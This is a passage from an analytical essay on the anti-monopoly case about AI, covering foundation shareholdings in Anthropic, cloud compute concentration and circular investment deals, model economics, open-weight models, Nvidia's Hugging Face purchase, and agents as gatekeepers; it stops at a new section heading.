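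The split applied to both Class A and Class N stock. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the two classes differ only in voting and conversion, so the sum is the same whichever class the funders own. It does assume that there was no other split after March 2024. Grigera Naón's figures support this. They put the value of FTX shares that sold for $1.34 billion at about $35 billion, or 26 times as much, which is what a single ten-for-one split gives at the $78 that was then the top of the expected price range. (The article credits Jane Street, a trading firm, with all $1.34 billion, but The Block puts the firm's part of the March sale at $100 million.)

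The shares that the three funders bought would therefore have been worth about $207 million at the listing price: $138 million for Ford's, $41.5 million for Omidyar's and $28 million for Nathan Cummings's. Grigera Naón names Ford among the FTX buyers who stood to gain from the listing, which suggests that it still held shares that week, but does not mention the other two. Without a record of any sales, it is unclear whether the funders still own all the shares they bought.

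The foundations' 2026 tax returns, which they will file in 2027, should help. They may not settle the question for Omidyar, which did not specify in its announcement whether its foundation or its LLC had bought the shares. The difference also matters because only the foundation would have to use its gains for charity.

### Whether the shares affect the grants

In 2024 the conflict of interest was small, because Omidyar had $1.5 million in Anthropic, compared with $38.1 million in foundation grants that year. If Omidyar has kept its shares, they are now worth more than all of those grants. Ford's position is less awkward, because $138 million is less than 1% of its roughly $16 billion in assets.

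A funder with this much at stake could avoid paying for work that might lower Anthropic's value. It might turn down a campaign for publicly owned AI models that would compete with Claude, or one against Amazon's and Google's investments in the company. The grants so far show no sign of this. After buying the shares, Ford increased its support for Open Markets and the American Economic Liberties Project, and it also funded AI Now. Omidyar backed SB 53, whose rules apply to Anthropic, but Anthropic endorsed the bill too, so Omidyar's support is weak evidence of its independence.

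Grantees could have shown a subtler bias by continuing to criticise Google, Amazon and Microsoft while going easy on Anthropic, and the size of the grants would not reveal this. Detecting it would require comparing how often and how harshly the funded groups criticised Anthropic and OpenAI before and after March 2024, and making the same comparison for similar groups without money from the three shareholders. If only the funded groups had softened towards Anthropic, the suspicion of bias would be hard to dismiss.

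The purchase is also hard to reconcile with the grantees' argument that a company's good intentions cannot make up for a lack of outside control. Omidyar Network justified the investment largely by Anthropic's intentions and self-governance. One can hold both views, for instance by thinking that Anthropic is better than its rivals and that all of them need regulating. But grantees could tell from the announcement which AI company their donor admired.

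Foundations could reduce the problem by keeping staff who manage a shareholding out of decisions about grants that affect the company, and by asking grantees to mention the shareholding when they write about it. Neither Omidyar's announcement nor ImpactAlpha's article describes such a rule, though the funders may well have one. At the top of Omidyar, there was no such separation in 2024. Kubzansky arranged the purchase himself while running the organisation that made the grants, and in the announcement he spoke with some pride of managing "both our grants and our capital for social good". That approach is sensible for an investor who wants shares and grants to serve one purpose, but it also gives the person managing both a conflict of interest.

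Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, major funders of AI safety work who invested early in Anthropic, dealt with their own conflict by moving their shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, AsiaOne reports. This would do little for Ford or Nathan Cummings, whose investment gains already have to serve charitable purposes, and a nonprofit that owns shares still benefits when the price rises. Selling the shares would end the conflict. Now that Anthropic trades on a stock exchange, the three funders no longer need to find a private buyer, and they could spend the profit on groups that criticise the company.

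## The case about compute and cloud services

The anti-monopoly movement's most developed argument about AI concerns the companies that own the data centres. AI Now, which Omidyar, Ford and MacArthur all fund, made it at length in the second chapter of *Artificial Power*, published in June 2025. Open Markets had made a similar case in November 2023, in *AI in the Public Interest*, arguing that the companies already dominant online were set to dominate AI too, partly because they own the cloud. The reasoning runs as follows:

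1. The most capable models need huge amounts of compute, and compute is scarce.
2. A few companies own most of it.
3. Developers therefore have to accept those companies' terms.
4. So the owners profit whichever developer wins.

The argument reaches an ambitious conclusion, which the AI Now Institute puts as "the house always wins". The large cloud companies can afford years of losses on their own AI products while collecting fees from other companies whose chatbots run on their servers.

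### How scarce compute is

Much of what outsiders know about the cloud deals comes from the FTC. In January 2024 it ordered the companies in three partnerships to hand over information about them: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

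The companies' own documents support the claim that compute is scarce. One cloud company wrote that training compute was the main limit on a model's performance. In 2023 a cloud company admitted internally that it was turning away a growing number of start-ups, which needed chips for short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. Microsoft and Amazon told investors in 2024 that demand for AI capacity exceeded their supply.

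That evidence is at least two years old, but the shortage seems to have lasted even though the industry has built many data centres since. Anthropic called the market for compute "intensely competitive" in its prospectus, the document it had to publish before listing its shares (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and told investors that failing to get enough was a significant risk.

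### Measuring who owns the cloud

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a rough way to check the claim that a few companies own most of the compute. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives the market research firm Synergy Research Group's latest estimates of companies' shares of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure.

| Company | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Contribution to HHI |
|---|---|---|
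| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Alibaba, Oracle | 4% each | 32 |
| SpaceX | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others | about 1% each | 12 |
| **Total** | **about 90%** | **1,358** |

Companies too small to list make up the remaining 10%. If none of them has more than 1%, they add at most 10 points, so the index is about 1,360. Rounding in the published shares could move it by up to about 100 points either way. It would still be well below 1,800, the level above which the antitrust agencies start to presume a merger is illegal.

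The market has also become slightly less concentrated. A year earlier the three leaders had shares of 29%, 20% and 13%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Those shares contributed 1,410 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The three now contribute 1,293, mainly because Amazon lost three percentage points of market share and Google gained three.

On these figures, the cloud market is an oligopoly with many smaller firms. The agencies could still stop the leaders from merging. If Microsoft and Google merged their cloud businesses, the index would rise by 2 × 19 × 16 = 608, to about 1,970, and the merged firm would have 35% of the market. The deal would therefore fail both of the agencies' tests.

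However, the index is a poor measure of control over AI developers, mainly because it covers the wrong market. Synergy counts spending on storage, databases and ordinary web hosting along with AI chips, and it includes Chinese companies from which an American developer is unlikely to rent. If only the three hyperscalers could supply a frontier developer, and they kept their present relative sizes, the index would be about 3,470 (1,293 ÷ 61² × 10,000). That definition is too narrow, because SpaceX now rents out compute on the same scale, but no one has published shares of the market for renting large clusters of AI chips. The index for that market could lie anywhere between the one based on Synergy's figures and 3,470.

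Even a well-defined market would leave out much of what worries the critics. Customer spending does not include the machines that Google keeps for training Gemini. The index also treats every company in the table as independent, but Anthropic, listed as a competitor of Amazon and Google, rents its machines from both. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

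### How a cloud deal works

Amazon's first deal with Anthropic shows the basic pattern. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic committed to spending $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Suppose, for illustration, that providing those services costs Amazon $2.5 billion. If Amazon invested the full $4 billion, it would get that money back as revenue, and its stake would have a net cost of $2.5 billion. Anthropic would get the computing it needs and in effect pay for it with a share of the company.

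The FTC's staff used the term "circular spending" for arrangements in which an AI developer spends a cloud company's investment on that company's services. By the end of 2024, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested. One company said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract. The staff doubted that the two were separate, because several companies linked them in internal documents, and one listed the chance of a large cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership.

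A cloud company that invests in an AI developer often gets more than shares and a customer. AI Now Institute reported that in mid-2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue and had access to its intellectual property. The FTC's staff found that partnerships gave cloud companies advance notice of important decisions, confidential sales figures and details of how the developer trained its models. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and at least one developer could not release a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

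Leaving a cloud provider is also hard. At the time of the study, Amazon and Google offered the chips they design only through their own clouds, so a developer that relied on those chips and wanted to leave would have had to rewrite software as well as move its data. Google has since sold some of its chips outright. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

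The study is good evidence of what the contracts contain but much weaker evidence of harm, because the staff gathered nothing from rivals or customers and did not try to judge whether the deals were illegal or had reduced competition. They wrote that the partnerships "could" raise switching costs and "might" affect other developers' access to compute. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further in the FTC's press release, saying such deals can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need. The staff had decent evidence of lock-in, but their evidence on start-ups was little more than press reports of long waits and the 2023 admission about customers being turned away. They did not know whether that company's shortage had since eased.

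In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported the report only in part, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him.

### Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders

The three partnerships in the FTC's study involved about $24 billion of investment. Two years later, one developer's dealings with its suppliers are many times larger. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also sold $26.0 billion of stock privately to seven chip and cloud companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of the stock and Broadcom about $1 billion.

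Some of this money came from earlier commitments. Google had already agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions, and its purchase used up half of that. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid half of that early.

Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, owns shares in the company, and has offered to lend it up to $42 billion towards its chip rent. Interest on the loan would be added to the debt rather than paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

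Far more money is due to flow from Anthropic to its cloud providers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity: about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic therefore owes Google about $12 for each dollar Google spent on shares in November.

The deals are only partly circular, because the seven suppliers' $26 billion would cover less than a tenth of the minimum bill from those three clouds. Loans will cover some of the rest, but most has to come from customers, who can leave at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes this as a mismatch that could badly strain Anthropic's finances if demand slows.

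The suppliers' shares carry no vote on general matters, so any influence they have over Anthropic comes from contracts. For example, Google can make some of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might serve their own AI products first when compute is short, and might learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows only that the suppliers could do these things. Zinner similarly says that the existence of the contracts doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

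### Who keeps the profits

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. At the listing price, the notes gave Amazon a claim on shares worth about $152.8 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

This is weaker support for AI Now's conclusion than it looks, because Amazon made that money by backing a developer that succeeded. If Anthropic had failed, Amazon would have lost most of its investment and a very large customer. To profit whichever developer wins, a company needs interests in several competing developers. Google comes closest, since it rents machines to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it through Gemini. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main backer, has moved in the same direction. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion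 on Microsoft's cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Anthropic's spending is also evidence against the claim that developers must accept the terms set by the owners of compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later, it spent 55% of its revenue, which had reached $16.3 billion (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If the owners could dictate terms, they should have taken most of the added revenue, and they didn't. This evidence is limited because Anthropic had ordered much of the capacity in advance, and its revenue then grew faster than it had planned for. The prices in its next round of contracts will be better evidence.

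### Buying from several clouds

The obvious objection to the critics' argument is that a developer can make the cloud companies compete for its business. OpenAI is no longer limited to Microsoft. Anthropic rents from all three hyperscalers and several smaller companies, and in 2026 it signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, about as much as it owes Google or Amazon. Anthropic has also spent years on software that assigns work to suitable chips, including those from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. To depend less on its competitors, it is leasing data centres that partners will build and run, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

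AI Now had anticipated part of this. It argued that Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept what mattered more: a share of OpenAI's revenue, access to its technology and, at the time, the sole right to host the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. AI Now also doubted that newer cloud companies offered a real alternative. CoreWeave, the best known of them, was deep in debt and sold most of its capacity to the large technology companies it was supposed to compete with.

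The objection seems to me too strong to dismiss in that way.

Anthropic can take $120 billion of business to a newcomer, so it does not have to accept whatever Amazon offers. But it has reduced its dependence on three competitors partly by renting from a fourth, SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Anthropic also still owes the $276 billion in minimum payments it has already promised.

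Smaller developers have much less choice. A start-up that needs a few thousand chips for a month can't offer a large contract or afford to rewrite its software for four kinds of chip.

### DeepSeek and the demand for compute

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest, apparently trained with a fraction of the compute. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day. If good models no longer needed vast data centres, owning them would matter much less.

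AI Now's main reply is that cheaper AI would lead people to use far more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Whether it happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a new method divides the compute needed for each task by *k*, and developers pass the whole saving on to users. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant *ε*, users will want *k*^*ε* times as many tasks, and total compute will change by a factor of

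*k*^*ε* ÷ *k* = *k*^(*ε* − 1)

Total compute use rises if the elasticity *ε* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. If each task needs a tenth as much compute and *ε* is 1.3, people run about 20 times as many tasks and use twice as much compute overall. If *ε* is 0.7, they run five times as many tasks and use half as much.

AI Now was right about the direction of demand. Haranas reports that spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year. We can't calculate the elasticity of demand from this figure, since models also became far more useful over that time, but efficiency gains plainly did not cause demand for data centres to collapse.

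Rising demand explains why cloud companies keep earning, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer could now build a competitive model without them, which is the more serious challenge to the critics. AI Now argues that the most advanced models still take enormous amounts of compute to train and run, because newer ones reason at length before answering. It adds that DeepSeek probably trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's, a method called distillation. If so, DeepSeek's low costs depended on OpenAI's earlier heavy spending, and cheap methods may help a company follow the leaders but not overtake them.

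AI Now argues that cloud companies benefit if compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if models become more efficient, because their costs fall. This overreaches, because the companies could build too much and have to pay for half-empty data centres. The argument also fits badly with AI Now's description, in the same chapter, of AI as an unproven technology with little market demand, since it assumes enough demand to absorb every gain in efficiency. The low estimate of demand has held up less well, given that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

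### Competition between suppliers

Cloud companies also need the developers. The FTC's staff found that some gave their partners discounts well beyond their advertised ones, along with engineers and help finding customers. One cloud company feared that it would fall behind in generative AI without its partner. Another wanted to make sure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips. The terms of Anthropic's November share sale also suggest this need, since seven of the world's most powerful technology companies paid the same price as the public for shares that carried no general vote.

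Critics can reply that this competition benefits only the few developers worth competing for. One cloud company complained internally that a handful of large customers on steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. If so, rivalry between Amazon, Google and Microsoft may strengthen Anthropic and OpenAI while making it harder for other developers to compete with them. This argument is plausible, but one company's complaint is thin evidence, and the argument would be weaker if chips were less scarce.

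### Long contracts as ordinary finance

Long commitments are normal where building is expensive. Lenders to a gas pipeline usually want customers to promise to pay for its capacity for years, whether or not they use it. A company that builds a data centre for one developer has reason to want the same commitment, because the developer could threaten to leave once the money is spent. On this view, other companies are willing to build for Anthropic because it guarantees minimum payments, and loans from a supplier such as Broadcom are a familiar way to help a fast-growing customer pay.

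This explains most of what looks strange about the circular payments. It works less well for cloud companies that could easily find another customer, because they have less need of a long commitment to protect them. One such company wrote, in a document that FTC staff read, that if its partner ran out of money it could rent the machines to others or use them itself.

The need for finance does not explain every term in these contracts. A bank lending to a developer would ask for its accounts and a promise of repayment, but not for its training methods, early access to its models or the right to train a competing model on its output. Those terms are useful mainly to a rival, and the critics' case would be stronger if they focused more on them and less on the size of the deals.

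## The case about data, models and access to users

A developer that can rent enough chips still needs data to train on, a model that people will pay for and a way to reach them. The anti-monopoly movement argues that the older technology companies also have an advantage in all three.

Open Markets made this argument at length in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (Von Thun and Hanley, 2024), a report published with Mozilla in October 2024. Mozilla's Firefox browser competes with Google's Chrome, but most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Von Thun and Hanley list five resources that a few companies control: computing power, data, capital, technical experts and "ecosystems", meaning families of linked products such as Google's phone software, browser and search engine. They wrote that the large companies were ahead but had not yet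 entrenched their power over AI as they had in other markets, so governments still had time to act. Two years later, some of their predictions have held up much better than others.

### The data feedback loop

A popular AI service records what people ask and which answers they like. Its developer can use this data to train the next version, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's ratings. The better product attracts more users, who produce more data. Von Thun and Hanley expect this loop to make it "exceptionally difficult" for newcomers to challenge the leaders.

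Whether such a loop snowballs depends on two numbers. Suppose that 1% more data makes the product *a* percent better, that a 1% better product attracts *b* percent more users, and that data grows in line with users. A 1% lead in users then produces a further lead of *ab* percent, which produces another of (*ab*)², and so on. If *ab* is below 1, the total is

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *ab*)

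If *ab* is above 1, the lead keeps growing until everyone uses the same product. Extra data usually helps less and less, which keeps *a* small. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 3, a 10% lead in users grows to about 14% and stops there.

Both numbers are hard to measure for chatbots, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests a weak loop. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, judged such effects "relatively minor" compared with the advantages of large-scale production. OpenAI got to market first with ChatGPT, even though Google had far more user data and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anthropic's models are among the best, though it has never had nearly as many users as ChatGPT.

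Competitors can also get around this loop. They can train on a leading model's output, as DeepSeek probably did with OpenAI's, and so get some of the benefit of that model's users. In subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, a model can learn by trial and error without any users. Vipra and Korinek point out that artificial data and self-play need more computing power, so they may only move the advantage from companies with data to companies with computing power.

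The critics' argument about user data applies better to search engines than to chatbots. A search engine learns from clicks which page answers an unusual query, and it needs an enormous number of users to receive that query more than once. A language model can often answer an unusual question by combining things it learned elsewhere.

Personal records make an assistant more useful to the person they describe, but no better for anyone else. Customers are reluctant to leave an assistant that can read their email and remembers what they bought last year. Companies that already run their users' email and calendars therefore have a head start. The argument from personal records seems much stronger than the one from the general feedback loop, but it is mostly about access to users.

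### What it costs to make a model

Vipra and Korinek's paper is the standard economic account of why a few companies might dominate AI models. It is hard to dismiss as the work of either the industry or its critics, because its publisher, the Brookings Institution, takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, and Vipra co-wrote a study of computing power for AI Now that came out the same month.

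Training a model costs a great deal, and answering one more question costs little. If training costs *F*, each query costs *c* to answer and the developer answers *q* queries, the average cost is

*F* ÷ *q* + *c*

The average falls as *q* rises, so a large developer can undercut a small one. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. The first two rows below use $100 million for training, the last uses $1 billion, and the other figures are invented to show how the formula works.

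| Training cost | Cost per query | Average cost at 10 billion queries | Average cost at 100 billion queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.2 cents | 1.2 cents | 0.3 cents | 4.0 |
| $100 million | 2 cents | 3 cents | 2.1 cents | 1.4 |
| $1 billion | 2 cents | 12 cents | 3 cents | 4.0 |

In the first row, the smaller developer's costs are four times as high, and it would struggle to survive. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. This tendency is stronger because the models are useful for many purposes. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code. A single producer would avoid the waste of training several models for the same tasks, but it could also overcharge for them.

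The second row shows that the advantage of size shrinks if queries are not as cheap as assumed. Newer models reason at length before they answer, which raises the cost of each query. Training has also become far more expensive, and the third row shows that this can restore the advantage.

So far the market has concentrated without becoming a monopoly. In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the main producers of frontier models, and the same three lead at the end of 2026. That supports their view that few companies can compete at the frontier, but none of the three has driven out the others, probably in part because the market grew so fast. A larger market may allow several firms to cover training costs that only one could cover in a smaller market, and Anthropic alone now takes in billions of dollars a quarter. Models also go out of date within months, so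 a developer that falls behind has another chance to compete with its next model.

But Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, and the fall in prices fits this well. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Sixteen months later it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that came close to GPT-4 on many tests, to read the same amount.

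Falling AI prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant *ε* above 1, a monopolist's most profitable price is *c* × *ε* ÷ (*ε* − 1), where *c* is its cost per query. With an elasticity of 2, it would charge twice its cost, so a 99% fall in cost would also cut the price by 99%. Customers who dislike one developer's terms can go to several others, which is stronger evidence of competition.

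Businesses that build products on these models are less secure. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* argues that a developer can compete with its own business customers and also decide how they use its models. Anthropic, for example, sells a coding tool, Claude Code, as well as the models that other coding tools run on. In June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. Anthropic's reason for not supplying a competitor was understandable, but Windsurf's customers lost a service because of a dispute between two much larger companies, and this kind of harm can happen without a monopoly.

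### Open-weight models and Hugging Face

Open-weight models are the best counterexample to the claim that a few companies will control AI. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't withdraw them or raise the price. Anyone with suitable machines can run the model, and cloud companies compete to run it for everyone else. The best open-weight models come from China and are only some months behind the closed models. A closed developer can therefore charge a premium for a task only until a free model does it well enough.

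Critics reply that some customers will pay heavily for a model that is months ahead, for instance to find flaws in software before attackers do, and that most users of an open model still have to rent machines to run it. They also argue that openness may not last. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* recalls that today's large platforms championed openness when they were growing, and warns of the same pattern in AI. Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that Meta, which was then giving its models away, was trying to become the main player among open models because it was not the first mover. The Chinese developers are also behind the leaders, and one that caught up might well keep its next model closed.

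That would not affect the models it had already released, which would still cap prices, though the cap would matter less as closed models improved.

Developers find and download most open models through one website, Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for the company that runs it (Euronews, *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, 2026). About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to a staff retention scheme, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

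The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department would not discuss the deal, but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. The department doesn't sound eager to sue, though one sentence from a press office is weak evidence.

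Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would be a vertical merger, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is little help in judging it. The main question is whether Nvidia could use the site to weaken other chip designers. For example, it could adapt the site's software to its own chips first, or study downloads to learn what its competitors' customers are doing. Vipra and Korinek list AMD, Intel and Qualcomm alongside Nvidia as investors in Hugging Face in 2023, so the purchase would give Nvidia control of a site in which its competitors also had a stake.

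The deal is less obviously a threat to open models themselves. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, so it has good reason to keep open models free and plentiful. Another site could also host them, since the files are easy to copy, but developers would have to change habits and software built around Hugging Face. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and, according to EconoTimes, not to favour its own hardware. Unless the department makes that promise a condition of the merger, only Nvidia will be responsible for keeping it.

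As of 4 December, the companies still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Stan writes that the department was reportedly examining whether another Nvidia deal, worth $20 billion and made with the chip company Groq, was arranged to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives but did not buy the company. Von Thun and Hanley had warned about such arrangements in 2024, after Microsoft hired the chief executive and much of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection.

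### Assistants built into phones and office software

A company that makes a phone's operating system can decide which assistant opens when someone presses a button, and which assistants may read the screen or act inside other apps. Microsoft can add its assistant, Copilot, to the Word and Excel that an office already pays for, and Meta has put chatbots into WhatsApp, whereas a start-up has to persuade each customer to seek out its product. Von Thun and Hanley call such established products "automatic pathways to commercialization".

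*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, by Colville (2026) of Open Markets, gives an idea of how many pathways there are by listing 29 Google products alongside Google's assistant and 18 Microsoft products alongside Copilot. These totals measure the size of each company's range, not the number of unfair practices. Its chart sorts products by whether they steer users to the company's own services or share data with its assistant, with a category for products that do neither.

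Access can matter even more than the preset choice. Bologa (2026) explains in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* that an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply to move a meeting. If Google's assistant can do this on an Android phone and a rival can't, the rival is a worse product, however good its model is. In a decision of 16 July 2026, the European Commission required Google to give rival AI services access to operating-system features that Google's own services use. Bologa supports wider access but warns against treating every objection from Google as an excuse, because a rival assistant with these powers would also handle people's private information and act in their name.

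The best test of the critics' claim is whether assistants with built-in distribution have beaten those without it. Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, PPC Land reported. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September. Tech.eu had reported more than 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. The totals are not comparable, because Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users, but the growth rates roughly are. Gemini grew by 54% and OpenAI by at most 50%, from a larger audience. Google's phones, browser and search engine have probably helped Gemini, but they haven't stopped people from choosing OpenAI, which owned none of these.

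Apple is an even clearer case. It controls the iPhone completely, yet Colville describes it as still struggling to make its own assistant, Siri, work. In 2024 Apple announced that it would build ChatGPT into Siri, which meant it had to get the technology from a start-up.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank generally sceptical of new competition rules, sees no reason to assume that AI will develop as earlier digital technologies did, but it accepts that large companies have strong incentives to build AI into their existing products. The evidence supports both points. Good placement can't make a poor assistant succeed, but it may determine which of two good ones people use. If the leading assistants become too similar for most people to tell apart, many will use whichever is already on the screen, and the critics' argument will get stronger.

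### Agents between buyers and sellers

Since the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers, according to Colville. An agent carries out tasks such as booking a table or buying groceries, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. Open Markets published two reports about agents in 2026.

*Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report by Sally Hubbard that the Open Markets Institute published in June, is about whether AI agents are loyal to their users. A lawyer or estate agent has a legal duty to serve the client. Hubbard asks how someone buying an airline ticket could know that an AI agent had found the best fare, when the agent's owner might be taking a cut. She separates this from AI alignment, which is whether an AI does what people intend, because an agent could work exactly as its developer intended and still cheat the customer.

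Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November, deals with concentration. Colville warns that people could stop visiting dozens of shops and apps and instead give their instructions to one agent. Sellers would have to reach customers through the agent's owner, which could charge them commission or favour those that paid for a better position. Position would matter more than in a search engine, because an agent may buy its first choice without showing the customer a list. Over time the agent would also accumulate personal records and connections to other services, which would make leaving inconvenient.

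An agent's owner could charge businesses more if people use only that agent. If a hotel makes a profit of $20 on a room and the traveller books only through one agent, the owner can demand almost all of the $20, because a hotel that refuses loses the guest. If the traveller also checks a second agent that charges $3, the hotel can leave the first and still get the booking, so the first agent's owner can't charge much more than $3.

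Colville argues that competition would lower the risks, because users could leave an agent that treated them badly. This would help users, but it would protect sellers less. Six agents could compete fiercely for travellers and still each overcharge hotels if every traveller used only one agent. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Some of the hotels' money would reach travellers as cheaper or better agents, but the hotels would still pay too much. Rules that make it easy to switch agents would therefore solve only part of the problem. Travellers would also have to use several agents at once, or hotels would need another way to reach them.

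Most of this is still a forecast. Colville writes that an owner "could" charge excessive commissions and "might" favour advertisers, but he also predicts that commercial pressure will "almost certainly" push companies towards harmful behaviour. That prediction is very strong for products that are a few months old, though the history of smartphones gives it some support. *AI Agents at the App Store Gates* (Parekh, 2026) describes Apple's and Google's app stores as having been toll gates for over fifteen years. The French competition authority shared Open Markets' interest and had already published an opinion on competition among AI agents in July.

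Agents could also weaken the companies that stand between buyers and sellers. An agent acting in its user's interest could compare every shop, cancel unused subscriptions and move the user's records to a competing service, tasks people are too busy or bored to do. Hubbard accepts that agents from new companies could help merchants and workers against the existing platforms. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) also describes a major opportunity to challenge these platforms, but predicts that the first successful agents will belong to platform companies, old or new. Users may prefer an agent from a platform they already know, and the platforms can buy or obstruct new companies that threaten them.

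### How independent the new giants are

The rise of OpenAI and Anthropic is the clearest evidence that newcomers can enter the market. The critics reply that only two newcomers have reached the frontier, and that both still depend on older companies. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and rent it computers. Parekh writes that OpenAI is building most of its own app store, but that Apple and Google still own the operating systems and handle the payments.

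Dependence on larger companies has not restrained the new AI companies as much as the critics expected. Von Thun and Hanley wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had "little, if any, incentive" to compete aggressively with Microsoft, because it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. They also thought Microsoft would be reluctant to compete directly with OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI now sell personal agents to the same consumers, and Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. The prediction failed largely because OpenAI found other suppliers and could more easily risk losing Microsoft's support.

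The claim that the new giants are few is harder to answer. A market can be open enough for two start-ups to reach the top and still leave most people dealing with a handful of companies. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* foresees that newcomers might keep the structure of the platform economy while "changing those at its head". An economist concerned with prices and innovation could be fairly content with that, since the threat of being replaced keeps the leaders competing. Someone who objects to private power in itself would still object, because users and small businesses would have as little say over what OpenAI does as over what Google does.

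## Why the critics put corporate power ahead of other AI problems

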